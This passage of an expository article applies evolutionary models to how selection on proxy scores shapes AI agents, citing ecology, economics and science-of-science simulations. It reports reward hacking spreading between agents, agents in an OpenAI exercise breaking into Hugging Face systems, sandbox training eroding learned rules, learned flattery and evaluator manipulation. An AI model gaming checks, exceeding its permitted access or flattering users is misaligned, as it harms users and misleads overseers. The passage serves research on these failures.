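Lasting differences between products can have other causes. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers that differ in how effectively they turn investment into various capabilities. It finds that they keep different relative strengths even as the top of the rankings gets more crowded. If branching is the cause, each type should also do better when it is rarer. A developer could test this by changing the mix of agents on a platform and seeing whether their relative success changes.

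The clean split into extremes also depends on only one trait evolving. In *Evolution of cooperation and costly incentives in the continuous snowdrift game* (2016), players choose how much to invest in a shared benefit. In one simulation, the population's investment started at the maximum, fell to 0.5 and then branched, much as in the model above. But players could also evolve to reward cooperators. After the cooperative branch began paying rewards, the other branch's investment stopped falling, rose again and settled at 0.29 instead of zero.

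### When exploitation destroys demand

So far, exploitation has changed each agent's share of the business but not the total. Suppose users can't tell which agents are exploiting the proxy, so they leave the whole market as it gets worse. Let total demand be 1 − 1.5x, where x is the average level of exploitation. Lower demand reduces every agent's business by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which type spreads. Demand reaches zero at x = 2/3. With b = k = 1, selection moves x toward 1/(1 + h), which is above 2/3 whenever h is below 0.5.

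| h | Exploitation level favored by selection | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Vanishes on the way, at 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | Vanishes on the way, at 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | Falls to zero as the population arrives |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

With h = 0.25, a mutant at 0.65 can invade a population at 0.60. Selection favors this change, as it favored every step before it, even though it reduces demand from 0.10 to 0.025. Once the mutant has taken over, the market has lost three quarters of its remaining customers.

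Selection can drive a population extinct, which biologists call *evolutionary suicide*. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, explain that when fitness depends on what others do, what benefits individuals can differ from what benefits the population. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* models soil microbes that make enzymes, which release food for their neighbors as well as themselves. In a large population at a single isolated site, selection always favors investing less in the enzyme, until the population dies out. In smaller populations, chance sometimes lets a more cooperative strain take over.

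The mathematician Mats Gyllenberg describes evolutionary suicide as a sudden collapse from a fairly high population density. Demand in the example above shrinks gradually, as the host population does in some models of infectious disease. Fixed costs would make the collapse sudden. If suppliers needed a total demand of at least 0.3 to pay for training and servers, the market would fail once exploitation passed 0.47. To prevent that, h would have to be about 1.14, more than twice the earlier threshold.

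*Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that evolutionary suicide occurs in a variety of ecological models but that empirical researchers have given it little attention. In AI markets, much would depend on whether users can identify the agents that let them down. If they could, they would leave those agents and stay with the others. Exploitation would then reduce the exploiter's own fitness, much as a higher outcome weight does in the two-type model.

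### Large redesigns and unsettled populations

The method of Geritz and colleagues assumes that successors have the same trait as their parent except for occasional small mutations, and that the population settles down before the next mutation arrives. The second assumption is strong even in biology. Bovier and Kraut (2026), in *Stochastic individual-based models*, quote Hans Metz, one of the method's founders, as saying that it "holds good only rather rarely". Metz defends the method by arguing that its results are often fair approximations if researchers choose their applications carefully and don't expect too much detail.

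AI development violates these assumptions much more severely. A new release can change a model's data, training method and instructions at once. Changes are large even in small experiments. In one of the simulated markets in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), about 2 of the 20 agents went bankrupt each round, and a language model wrote each replacement's instructions by freely rewriting those of a successful agent. With so much turnover, the population has little time to settle.

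AI agents can also pick up a behavior from agents that are not their parents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed agents in networks of 256 and tracked reward hacking, here meaning cheating to pass an automated check. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Cheating can therefore spread within a single generation, before any selection has taken place.

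Some results of the effort model hold even when mutants differ greatly from the population. If returns diminish, the invasion fitness at the singular point is −k(y − x*)²/2, so no mutant can invade, however different it is. Large jumps can still change how the population reaches that point. With b = k = h = 1, a full exploiter can invade a population at 0.2, and the two types then coexist for a while. But agents with intermediate effort do better than either type, and the population still ends up at 0.5.

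If returns increase, the outcome can depend on how much each redesign changes an agent. With b = 1, k = −1 and h = 1.8, small changes lead the population to full exploitation and leave it stuck there, because an agent that cuts its exploitation to 0.95 loses. But an agent that cuts it below 0.6 in a single redesign can invade. If a developer introduced agents with no exploitation, they would settle at about 17 percent of the population, and full exploiters would make up the rest. A developer that tested only small changes would wrongly conclude that reducing exploitation always fails.

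A different problem arises when scrutiny lags behind behavior, because exploitation can wipe out demand before scrutiny adjusts. If b = k = h = 1 again and scrutiny still reflects an old exploitation level of 0.2, the selection gradient is 1 − x − 0.2, which stays positive until x reaches 0.8. Exploitation can therefore pass 0.67, the level at which demand disappears. Up-to-date scrutiny would have stopped the population at 0.5, where a quarter of demand remains.

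The method's estimates of speed are even less reliable for AI. Brännström and colleagues give the usual formula, the canonical equation, which applies when mutations are rare and small. In it, the trait's rate of change is half the product of the mutation rate, the population size, the variance of mutations and the selection gradient. In the model of *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025), where selection acts on a noisy expression of inherited fitness, selecting too strongly slows adaptation because it favors lucky individuals over the fittest ones.

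### The nearest published models

No published model appears to apply adaptive dynamics to the objectives of AI systems, though several come close. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) describes self-play, in which an AI system trains against copies of itself, as a form of adaptive dynamics. In both, a single set of traits represents a whole population and changes according to how slightly different opponents would do against it. But the traits in that paper determine performance in a game, and the objective is fixed.

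Some older work on simple learners lets goals evolve. In *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011), players have an aspiration level, the payoff they treat as satisfactory, and both its starting value and the learning rate can mutate. The study uses adaptive dynamics to find which mutants can invade. Without learning, aspirations that started at zero rose only to about the payoff for mutual defection. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) compares learners that maximize their own payoff with learners that aim for a high joint payoff and an equal split, and finds that selfish learning is evolutionarily unstable. Neither study has a proxy that can diverge from an intended objective.

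Of recent AI research, *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) comes closest to evolving objectives directly. Each member of its population pairs a reward function, written as a short program, with an agent trained to maximize it. A pair survives only if its agent scores at least as high on the pair's reward function as every other agent in the population, and higher than random play. One language model then picks up to three surviving pairs as parents for each new reward function and describes the change to make, and another writes the code.

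This search algorithm makes large, directed changes, so adaptive dynamics would not describe it well. A reward function stays in the population if an agent can learn to excel at it, whether or not the reward is worth pursuing. The researchers use the resulting variety to build a library of skills. On ten card-game tasks not used during the evolution, a controller that switched between the evolved agents did better after 10,000 practice games than agents trained from scratch on each task for 20,000.

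## When revising an objective outgrows keeping it fixed

In the two-type model, the proxy fails on the same share of tasks in every generation, so the losses and gains from checking it also stay the same. But a real proxy can work for years and then fail everywhere at once, and how much an agent gains by revising its objective can depend on whether its rivals revise theirs. Biologists face a similar problem when they study the evolution of learning, in which an animal either inherits a fixed response to its surroundings or spends part of its life learning which response works.

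### When learning repays its cost

Inherited preferences can outlive the conditions that made them useful. Mayflies find water by the way it polarizes light. Dry asphalt polarizes light in much the same way, so some mayflies lay their eggs on roads. Biologists call this an *evolutionary trap*, in which a once-reliable cue now leads animals to bad choices. Polarized light is a proxy for water, and the mayfly is a fixed-proxy agent.

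Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated populations of 1,000 foraging animals to find out when selection replaces fixed preferences with learning. Each animal inherits a ten-node network that predicts the energy in a food item from a cue such as its color. An animal lives for 500 time steps and can spend an initial period learning. In each learning step, it samples one item, finds out how much energy the item contains, and adjusts four of the network's connections to reduce its error. It then forages for the rest of its life, choosing from five items at a time. Animals leave offspring in proportion to the energy they gather, and each step spent learning means one fewer meal. The relation between cue and energy changes from time to time.

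When the relation shifted a long way in every generation, animals that couldn't learn chose no better than at random. When the length of the learning period could evolve and the environment changed every generation, it settled at about 17 steps, or 3 percent of a lifetime. When the relation shifted only slightly, once in 100 generations, learning often disappeared, because inherited preferences kept up with the change and learners lost foraging time without any benefit. Learning also evolved less often in animals that lived for only 50 steps, since each step of learning took 2 percent of their lives.

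Large shifts every ten generations produced something like a repeated evolutionary trap. At each shift, the non-learners' choices suddenly got much worse, and they recovered only as the inherited preference evolved. Learning made these drops smaller.

Kozielska and Weissing fixed the learning period at 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations, because random networks can't use what they learn and selection might otherwise have removed learning before it became useful. A developer could also lose checking this way by adding it to agents that can't yet act on the results. The simulated animals also had an advantage that revising agents often lack, because they learned the true value of whatever they sampled.

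Selection can also preserve flexibility that no individual benefits from. In *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) simulated the evolution of plasticity, an organism's ability to develop differently in different environments. Each organism's trait equals an inherited baseline plus an inherited slope times a cue from the environment. A steeper slope means more plasticity and a larger fitness penalty. If each organism meets only one environment in its life, the fittest organism has the right baseline for that environment and a slope of zero.

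When the environment changed about every 4,000 generations, the population first reached the new target by changing both baseline and slope. It then had time to lose the penalized slope, and had to adapt again after the next change. When the environment changed every generation, plasticity evolved and lasted despite the penalty. Rago and colleagues attribute this to inefficient selection, in which the population never had time to perfect a fixed response to any one environment and so kept the changes that helped across environments. They report similar results with low mutation rates, and even when the population contained only one lineage at a time.

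By analogy, a developer that optimizes against one benchmark for a long time would tend to remove checking that uses extra resources, while one that often changes its benchmarks might keep it. But the cue in the simulation always correctly indicated which trait the environment required. A revising agent with an unreliable check would not get this benefit.

### When competitors adapt to each other

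An agent that does not learn can exploit rivals that do. McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a five-player game in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*. In each round, every player chooses one of two actions and scores a point for each player who chose the other action. If they all choose at random with equal odds, each averages 2 points per round.

Now suppose that four players learn from experience and the fifth always chooses the second action. The learners shift toward the first action until both actions earn them the same number of points on average. If each learner chooses the second action with probability p, the first action earns a learner 3p + 1 points on average and the second earns 3(1 − p), and these are equal when p = 1/3. Each learner still averages 2 points, but the fixed player averages 4 × 2/3, or about 2.67.

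This advantage lasts only while fixed players are uncommon. By the same arithmetic, if two players always choose the second action, they get 3 points each and the learners get 2. If three players do, they get only 2 points each and the learners get 3.

McNamara and colleagues also let learning evolve in simulated groups of ten animals. An animal could inherit a bias that made food seem more valuable when obtained in a particular way, so the reward it learned from differed from the food that determined how many offspring it had. In one game, each animal either searches for food or scrounges from those that find it. Selection moved the population toward a slight average bias and then, when reproduction was asexual, split it by the evolutionary branching described earlier. One simulation ended with a type that overvalued scrounged food, another that overvalued food it had found itself, and a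 nearly unbiased type that stayed flexible.

The pressure to split was very weak in a game about fighting over a resource. It also weakens as groups grow, because each player has less influence on what the others learn. In AI markets, the effect should therefore matter most where a few systems repeatedly adapt to each other, as a handful of pricing or bidding agents might.

### When a wrong model wins

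Economists have found a related advantage to being wrong. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies agents that learn from data but can consider only certain explanations of it. Here, a model is the set of explanations an agent can consider, and it is correct if it includes the true one. Agents act on the explanation that best fits their data. Whether their model spreads depends on the payoffs they actually receive, not the payoffs they expect.

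In one of their examples, two players each invest 1 or 2 units. Productivity equals b times their total investment, apart from random noise. A player receives its own investment times productivity, and pays a fee of c if it invests 2. With b = 1 and c = 5.5, a player's average payoffs are:

| | Partner invests 1 | Partner invests 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invest 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Invest 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

A player who understands the game always invests 1, because that gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. But two players who both invest 2 do better than two who both invest 1.

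Suppose some agents wrongly believe that something subtracts 6 from productivity. They estimate b from experience and have to overestimate it to make their model fit. If they make up almost the whole population and invest 2 with each other, they see a productivity of 4 and conclude that b = 2.5, since 4 × 2.5 − 6 = 4. With that estimate, they expect 2.5 from investing 2 with each other and only 1.5 from investing 1, so they keep investing 2.

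When the residents meet a rare newcomer with the correct model, they know it will invest 1. They now expect −2.5 from investing 2 and −1 from investing 1, so they also invest 1. The newcomer gets 2, while the residents get 2.5 from each other, so the correct model cannot invade.

If the correct model is already established, the wrong one fails. The few agents who hold the wrong model meet mostly partners who invest 1, see a productivity of 3 when they invest 2, and estimate b at 3. They expect 0.5 from investing 2 and 0 from investing 1, so they keep investing 2. They earn 0.5 per match, while the residents earn 2. He and Libgober call this a stability reversal and prove that it cannot happen between two models that each allow only one belief about the game. The reversal depends on the data agents learn from, which change with the makeup of the population.

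A wrong model can also displace an established correct one. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each unit either firm produces lowers the price by 1. Ignoring random variation, the price exceeds the cost of a unit by 12 minus total output. Two firms that understand this produce 4 units each, and each makes a profit of 16. A firm that thinks each unit lowers the price by only 0.5 settles on 6 units. Its well-informed rival's best response is to cut back to 3, and the misinformed firm makes a profit of 18. Its mistake works like a commitment to produce more, which leads the rival to produce less.

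The ability to learn can make a wrong model more competitive. He and Libgober construct a game with two equally likely situations that agents can tell apart only from their results. Rare newcomers with a wrong but flexible model average a payoff of 0.40, compared with 0.35 for residents with the correct model, because the newcomers learn a different useful mistake for each situation. Newcomers with a single fixed belief can average at most 0.325. Similarly, an AI agent that keeps learning may still be wrong about the intended objective. If it can test only certain explanations, selection may favor it because of the errors those explanations lead it to make.

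If an agent's payoff doesn't depend on what others do, a correct model is never at a disadvantage in equilibrium. An earlier version of the paper, *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020), makes an exception for cases in which the data cannot distinguish between the possible explanations. Correct models are also safe if there is only one situation, the agents know each other's strategies, and they can't recognize which model an opponent holds. The misinformed firm's advantage depends on its rival recognizing its model and cutting output in response.

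Which agents do better also depends on the game's payoffs. In one version of the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to continue or stop, and the total payoff grows each time they continue. He and Libgober consider agents who wrongly assume that an opponent is equally likely to stop at every turn. In the equilibrium with the most cooperation, these agents make up more than half the population, and the rest have correct beliefs. But in a more competitive version, in which a player gets nothing whenever the opponent stops, the agents with correct beliefs do better whatever the share of each type.

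A coding agent that works alone on a user's problem is closer to the case where correct models do well, while a wrong model can win in settings more like negotiation, where other agents know the agent's habits and adapt to them.

### When the proxy fails for every copy at once

He and Libgober measure success by average payoff. As they note, this may be the wrong measure if many agents suffer the same shock. Copies of an AI model are especially exposed to shared shocks, because they have the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes.

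Suppose the proxy matches the intended objective on every task in 95 percent of generations and fails on every task for all copies in the other 5 percent. In the two-type model, let c = 0.05, g = 0.3 and a = 0.95, so that the selector bases fitness almost entirely on outcomes.

| | Fitness in an ordinary generation | Fitness when the proxy fails | Average fitness | Average log fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
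| Fixed-proxy agent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.9525 | −0.150 |
| Revising agent | 0.95 | 0.935 | 0.9493 | −0.052 |

The fixed-proxy agent has the higher average fitness, but the revising agent wins in the long run. A lineage grows or shrinks by multiplication, so its size depends on the product of its fitnesses. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, which is why long-run growth follows the average logarithm. Over 20 generations with one failure, a fixed-proxy lineage shrinks to 5 percent of its original size and a revising lineage to 35 percent. (Both shrink because the best possible fitness in the model is 1, but only their relative size matters.)

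Average fitness is misleading because a few lucky histories raise it. A fixed-proxy lineage has only a 0.6 percent chance of avoiding failure for 100 generations. If it avoids failure, it stays at full size while a revising lineage almost disappears. In nearly every other history, the revising lineage far outgrows it.

The ratio of revising to fixed-proxy agents falls by 5 percent in each ordinary generation and rises 18.7-fold in each generation when the proxy fails. One failure therefore offsets about 57 ordinary generations. Revising agents outnumber fixed-proxy agents in the long run if the proxy fails in more than 1.7 percent of generations, although their average fitness is higher only if it fails in more than 5.3 percent.

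Which agent grows faster in the long run depends on when the proxy fails. If the proxy instead failed on 5 percent of tasks in every generation, the fixed-proxy agent would have a constant fitness of 0.9525 and the revising agent 0.9493. The fixed-proxy agent would then outgrow the revising agent, even though the proxy failed just as often overall.

Shared failures help revising agents only if the selector gives enough weight to outcomes:

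| Outcome weight (a) | Failure rate above which average fitness favors revising agents | Failure rate above which long-run growth favors them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Never | Never |
| 0.5 | 14.3% | 9.8% |
| 0.8 | 6.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 1.7% |

At a = 0.2, fixed-proxy agents stay ahead of revising agents even when the proxy fails completely. By the earlier threshold formula, revising agents gain from such a failure only if the outcome weight is above about 0.27.

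Revising agents also have to survive until the failure happens. If they start as half of a pool of 50, about 76 ordinary generations in a row would reduce their expected number to one. The calculation also assumes that nobody restores the failed systems from a backup.

### Matching the odds

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) bases a theory of AI selection on shared shocks. The copies in a lineage each choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to send a document, as its user asks, or withhold it because it is confidential. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action get m successors each, and the others get none.

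Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and conduct in the other 20 percent. A single copy has the best chance of success if it always chooses the task. But if every copy does that, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct.

If a share f of the copies chooses the task, the lineage grows by a factor of mf when the environment rewards the task and m(1 − f) when it rewards conduct. Its average log growth is

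ln m + 0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln(1 − f)

The slope of this expression is 0.8/f − 0.2/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.8. So the lineage grows fastest when the share of its copies making each choice matches how often that choice is rewarded. This is called *probability matching*. It works like diversification in investing, because some copies will have chosen correctly whatever happens.

*Growth regret* is the long-run growth a lineage loses by behaving differently from the growth-maximizing behavior. If the environment rewards the task with frequency p, Brennan and colleagues show that the regret equals

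p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when f = p. Its unit is the nat because it uses natural logarithms. After 100 generations, a lineage with a regret of 0.01 nats per generation is about 37 percent as large as the best lineage.

| Share of copies that choose the task | Chance that a given copy succeeds | Growth regret (nats per generation) |
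|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.193 |
| 80% | 68% | 0 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.044 |
| 99% | 79% | 0.429 |
| 100% | 80% | Infinite |

The matching result depends heavily on the assumptions that all copies face the same conditions and that a wrong choice leaves no successors, so it is not a general law of AI selection. If each copy served a different user with independent judgment, always choosing the task would be best. If the reward is common to all copies in only half of the generations, the best share is 0.88. If the reward is common to all copies in every generation, but copies that wrongly choose the task keep 10 percent of their successors, the best share is 0.89.

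Matching doesn't require revision either, since a lineage that always sent 80 percent of its copies to the task would grow as fast as any lineage that had learned to do so. Brennan and colleagues also prove that if a population starts with many fixed lineages whose values of f are spread evenly from 0 to 1, selection shifts the population's average f exactly as a simple learning rule would.

### Three ways to handle a conflict

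Designers usually don't know the reward frequencies in advance, and the frequencies differ between situations. Brennan and colleagues compare three policies for an agent under these conditions.

The *task-only policy* always completes the task, so it is the best policy in a sandbox, a test environment where an automatic scorer rewards only task completion. If an agent with this policy later enters an environment that sometimes rewards conduct, its lineage ends the first time the environment does so. A developer can therefore learn little from a high sandbox score about how the agent will behave outside the sandbox.

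Brennan and colleagues interpret an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 in this light. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks in which success was measured only by capturing a hidden string of text, called a flag. The intended route was closed for 30 to 40 percent of the targets. About 700 agents helped break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An outside investigation also found cases in which agents refused or showed restraint. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that none of this establishes how the agents acquired their behavior, so the incident illustrates their model but doesn't test it.

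The *fixed linear policy* gives the two objectives weights that never change. The more valuable the task is, the more likely the agent is to choose it, and the more important the rule is, the more likely the agent is to choose conduct. If the task's value has any weight, a valuable enough task outweighs any rule. If a request is urgent enough, an assistant with this policy will almost certainly send a document that nobody should ever send. If the designer gives the task's value no weight, the agent chooses the task at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it done.

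The *learned policy* counts how often each situation has rewarded the task. After n encounters with a situation, k of which rewarded the task, it chooses the task with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). Raising the value of the task doesn't affect this probability, which changes only with what the environment rewards. The policy is a revising agent in the sense used here if the rewards reflect the intended objective. Brennan and colleagues call this kind of learning *socialization* when people provide the rewards.

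They compared the policies in a simulated environment with 144 situations. In 60 of them, people never reward the task. The task-only lineage lasted 1.6 generations on average. The best possible fixed linear policy had a growth regret of 0.074 nats. The learned policy started worse but overtook it after about 1,260 generations, or 9 encounters with each situation. After 20,000 generations, the learned policy's regret was 0.005 nats.

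In one simulated history, the learned policy broke the rule more often than the fixed linear policy in 20 of the 60 situations where people never reward the task, despite its overall lead. A counting rule also has no data on situations it hasn't met, so it chooses the task half the time in them unless it can match the situation to a similar one.

### How later training undoes what an agent learned

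The learned policy adapts to new rewards as readily as it did to old ones, so later training in a sandbox can reverse it. Suppose an agent has met a situation 100 times and people have rewarded conduct every time. Its probability of choosing the task is then 1/102. If a sandbox then rewards the task every time, the probability reaches one half after 100 more encounters. In general, reversing the agent's habit takes about as many sandbox encounters as forming it took.

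The first violation comes much sooner than the reversal. With one action checked per encounter, an evaluator will probably see a violation within 12 sandbox encounters. After 1,000 encounters that rewarded conduct, reversal takes 1,000 sandbox encounters, but the first violation probably comes within 37. The time to the first violation grows only with the square root of the number of earlier encounters. Running 100 copies at once would reduce it from 37 encounters to about 4.

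An agent that gives more weight to recent experience has less protection against losing good habits. If each encounter moves its probability a tenth of the way toward the latest reward, seven sandbox encounters are enough to reverse its habit, no matter how much experience came before. But such an agent adapts faster when people's wishes really change. A developer therefore has to decide how much to protect good habits at the risk of preserving outdated ones.

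### Rules that experience cannot change

Developers could instead build in a prohibition, which makes an action unavailable whatever the agent experiences. This keeps later training from weakening the rule, but it also prevents the agent from discovering that the rule is wrong. Brennan and colleagues treat a prohibition as the extreme case of a learner with a strong initial belief in the rule. They calculate what happens over 139 encounters with a situation, both when the designer is right that people never reward the task and when people reward it 5 percent of the time.

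| Initial belief | Expected violations if the rule is right | Survival of 100 copies if the rule is right and any violation ends the deployment | Survival of 100 copies if the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.5 | Less than 0.01% | 92% |
| Strong, equivalent to 10,000 past cases | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

The last column assumes that the deployment ends if the environment rewards the task and none of the copies has chosen it. Under that assumption, when the designer is mistaken, a strong belief is nearly as likely as a prohibition to end the deployment. Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend prohibitions where the designer can be sure of the rule, and learning where human judgments are uncertain or likely to change.

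The dilemma is less severe if agents that wrongly refuse a task keep some of their successors. Selection can then favor refusing every time, even when people occasionally reward the task. A learner can always refuse while its estimate of the reward frequency is below a threshold, and start performing the task if evidence raises the estimate above it. The time to the first violation in a sandbox then grows in proportion to the amount of earlier experience, rather than to its square root.

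### What small networks learned

The learned policy follows an exact counting rule, which neural networks do not. Brennan and colleagues therefore trained small networks in the same 144 situations to see whether they would behave similarly. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and others used reinforcement learning to repeat their own successful actions. Within each group, one network trained only on the latest observation, while another also replayed its whole history.

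After 20,000 generations, the network that predicted rewards and replayed its history had a growth regret of 0.0011 nats, lower than the learned policy's. Without replay, its regret was 0.13. The reinforcement learners had regrets of 1.1 and 1.3. They came close to always choosing the action that the environment rewarded more often, which is best for a single copy but, as in the 80/20 example, disastrous for a lineage that faces shared shocks.

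The researchers then moved the networks into a sandbox. After about 21 encounters with each situation, the predictor with replay violated the rules 12 percent of the time. Predictors without replay violated them more than 97 percent of the time after only 3.5 encounters. The reinforcement learner with replay still followed the rules almost always, while the one without replay stopped following them entirely.

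An extra input marking the forbidden situations, those in which people never reward the task, did not make a predictor without replay safer. When the task was twice as valuable as any in training, the predictor with this input broke the rule 43 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the same kind of predictor without it.

These networks are tiny. Brennan and colleagues have proposed a similar experiment on a language model but have not yet run it. Still, the results suggest that developers should look at what an agent trains on and what it retains, as well as whether it can learn.

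Replay preserved bad habits as well as good ones. When the sandbox came first, the predictor with replay still broke the rules about 10 percent of the time after 20,000 generations of human rewards, whereas the one without replay fell below 10 percent within about 30 generations.

Learning also follows whatever the environment rewards. Brennan and colleagues write, "Selection favors what an environment rewards, not necessarily what humans ought to value." If users reward flattery in 80 percent of conversations of a certain kind, the learned policy will flatter in 80 percent of them. That policy would have low growth regret and still fail the intended objective. Long experience would then make the flattery harder to remove.

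The model also assumes that the environment sets rewards independently of what agents do, so it leaves out agents that manipulate their evaluators or change the standards by which people judge them, as GPT-4o may have done with its users' tastes. Such an agent could increase its rewards without serving people any better, and a learner that counts rewards would record this as success.

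## Simulated populations selected by a test or a metric

The models described so far have only a few types of agent or a single evolving trait, so they can mostly be solved with algebra. Simulations can follow many agents that differ in several ways, and can include luck. In a simulation, unlike in real data, the researcher knows every agent's true worth and can record it separately from the score that determines copying. The best-known simulation of this kind is about scientists.

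### Laboratories copied for their publications

In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated 100 labs that compete to publish. In the model, one in ten new hypotheses is true, and journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis but no negative ones. The number of publications is a proxy for the intended objective, reliable knowledge.

A new lab inherits three traits from its parent. *Power* is the chance of detecting a true effect. *Effort*, which runs from 1 to 100, is the care a lab takes to avoid false positives. The *replication rate* is the share of its studies that repeat published work. A lab with power W and effort e mistakes a false hypothesis for a true one with probability

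α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Labs start with W = 0.8 and e = 75, which gives α = 0.05. In each time step, the program removes the oldest of ten randomly chosen labs. It then picks another ten at random and copies the one with the most accumulated credit, sometimes with small random changes to its traits. No lab cheats or changes its methods on purpose.

When power could evolve and effort could not, labs ended up declaring every hypothesis true. Smaldino and McElreath consider this unrealistic, since institutions can measure some aspects of power and insist on them. They therefore held power at 0.8 and let effort evolve, and effort collapsed. Their formulas show why:

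| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started per time step | 0.625 | 1 |
| False-positive rate (α) | 5% | 67% |
| Publications per time step | 0.078 | 0.68 |
| True findings per time step | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Share of publications that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless lab publishes almost nine times as much. It also makes more true discoveries, because in the model it keeps its statistical power while working faster, but nobody can distinguish them from the false ones.

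The researchers then tried replication as a remedy. A lab lost 100 publications' worth of credit whenever another lab failed to reproduce one of its findings. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still collapsed, though more slowly.

To find out why, they compared careful and careless labs in a simpler simulation without evolution. With enough replication, the careful labs earned more on average, but a few careless labs escaped detection by luck and earned the most. The program copies the best of ten labs, so it copies the lucky ones. A developer that tests many AI systems and keeps only the top scorer could make the same mistake, even if it penalizes every failure it finds.

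Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 0.24, and it had not improved despite decades of advice. This fits their argument that better advice can't overcome bad incentives. However, the reviews show methods staying poor, whereas in the simulation they got steadily worse.

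### Replicating the model

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, describe an independent replication of the model. The programmer rebuilt it from the published description before looking at the original code, and Smaldino and McElreath joined the project only later. The new version reproduced the collapse of effort and four of the five figures compared.

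The fifth figure contained an error. The 2016 paper reported that when the replication rate could evolve, it rose slowly to about 8 percent. But the original program always used the starting rate of 1 percent, whatever rate a lab had inherited, so the trait had no effect on a lab's success. The apparent rise came from random changes, because the program cut off rates below zero, which limited decreases but not increases.

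In the corrected model, the replication rate climbs to nearly 100 percent and then falls. Selection favors replication at first because a replication always earns half the credit of a new finding, while a careful lab's new study yields a publishable result only 12.5 percent of the time. But a careless replication earns as much as a careful one, so effort keeps falling and the false-positive rate, α, keeps rising. Leaving aside the penalties for failed replications, new studies earn more credit than replications once α passes about 47 percent, because more than half of new studies come out positive.

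Selecting AI agents for the number of checks they run could produce a similar result. The agents whose checks used the fewest resources would spread, whether or not those checks found anything.

### Lotteries, rigor and open science

Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) used a related model in *Open science and modified funding lotteries* to look for remedies that don't require universities to change whom they hire. Labs inherit only their false-positive rate, which starts at 5 percent, and each study uses up a unit of funding. New labs still copy the methods of labs that publish the most.

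Giving grants at random slowed the decline, but the final result was no better than when grants went to the labs with the most publications. A lottery doesn't favor any lab, so it can't counteract selection for publications elsewhere in the system. Funding the most rigorous labs kept false positives low, particularly when grants were small. With very large grants, early luck mattered more, and the quality of methods could eventually decline even under this policy.

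Funders may not need to identify the best labs. In the model, a lottery that excluded only labs with false-positive rates of at least 30 percent often cut the share of false findings by 60 percent compared with an open lottery. But the model assumes that the funder knows each lab's actual false-positive rate. It also assumes that rigor doesn't slow a lab down, and Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge that dropping that assumption would probably weaken the remedies.

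Open science helped less on its own. Publishing negative results helped only when they counted for nearly as much as positive ones. Very effective but imperfect peer review reduced the share of false findings in journals but left the labs as careless as before. The same could happen if a developer filters out a chatbot's worst answers before users see them but still builds on whichever model gets the highest ratings. Users would see better answers while the models got worse, and the problem would reappear if the filter failed.

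In *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2023) propose rewarding groups of scientists instead of individuals, so that helping colleagues also counts. This would remove one conflict between a scientist's career and the common good. But publications would still be a flawed proxy if funders used them to judge the groups.

### When care also raises the score

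In the 2016 model, effort only ever reduces a lab's output. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed this assumption. In their model, effort also helps a lab choose better hypotheses, for instance by developing theory or reading earlier work. The chance that its hypothesis is true is

(b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e

which rises from b₀ at minimum effort toward b₁. With b₀ = 0.01 and b₁ = 0.25, the chance is 1 percent at e = 1 and about 23 percent at e = 10. True hypotheses produce more positive results, so theory now helps a lab publish.

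In simulations with these values, effort rose and false positives became rare, even without replication. When every lab was given hypotheses with a 25 percent chance of being true, effort collapsed as before, so good hypotheses protected careful research only if labs had to work to find them. In the two-type model, the equivalent would be checking that raises an agent's proxy score instead of lowering it. Revising agents would then win even if the selector ignored outcomes.

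Stewart and Plotkin find that minimum effort is always stable too, so this protection depends on where the population starts. Their formulas also imply that a lab that dropped to minimum effort in one step would call every hypothesis true and publish every study. Without replication, it would publish more than three times as much as its careful rivals could. Careful labs prevail in the simulations because mutations change effort by only one unit at a time. AI developers can make much larger changes between versions, so a population of careful systems would be less stable than a population of careful labs.

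### When agents also value the goal

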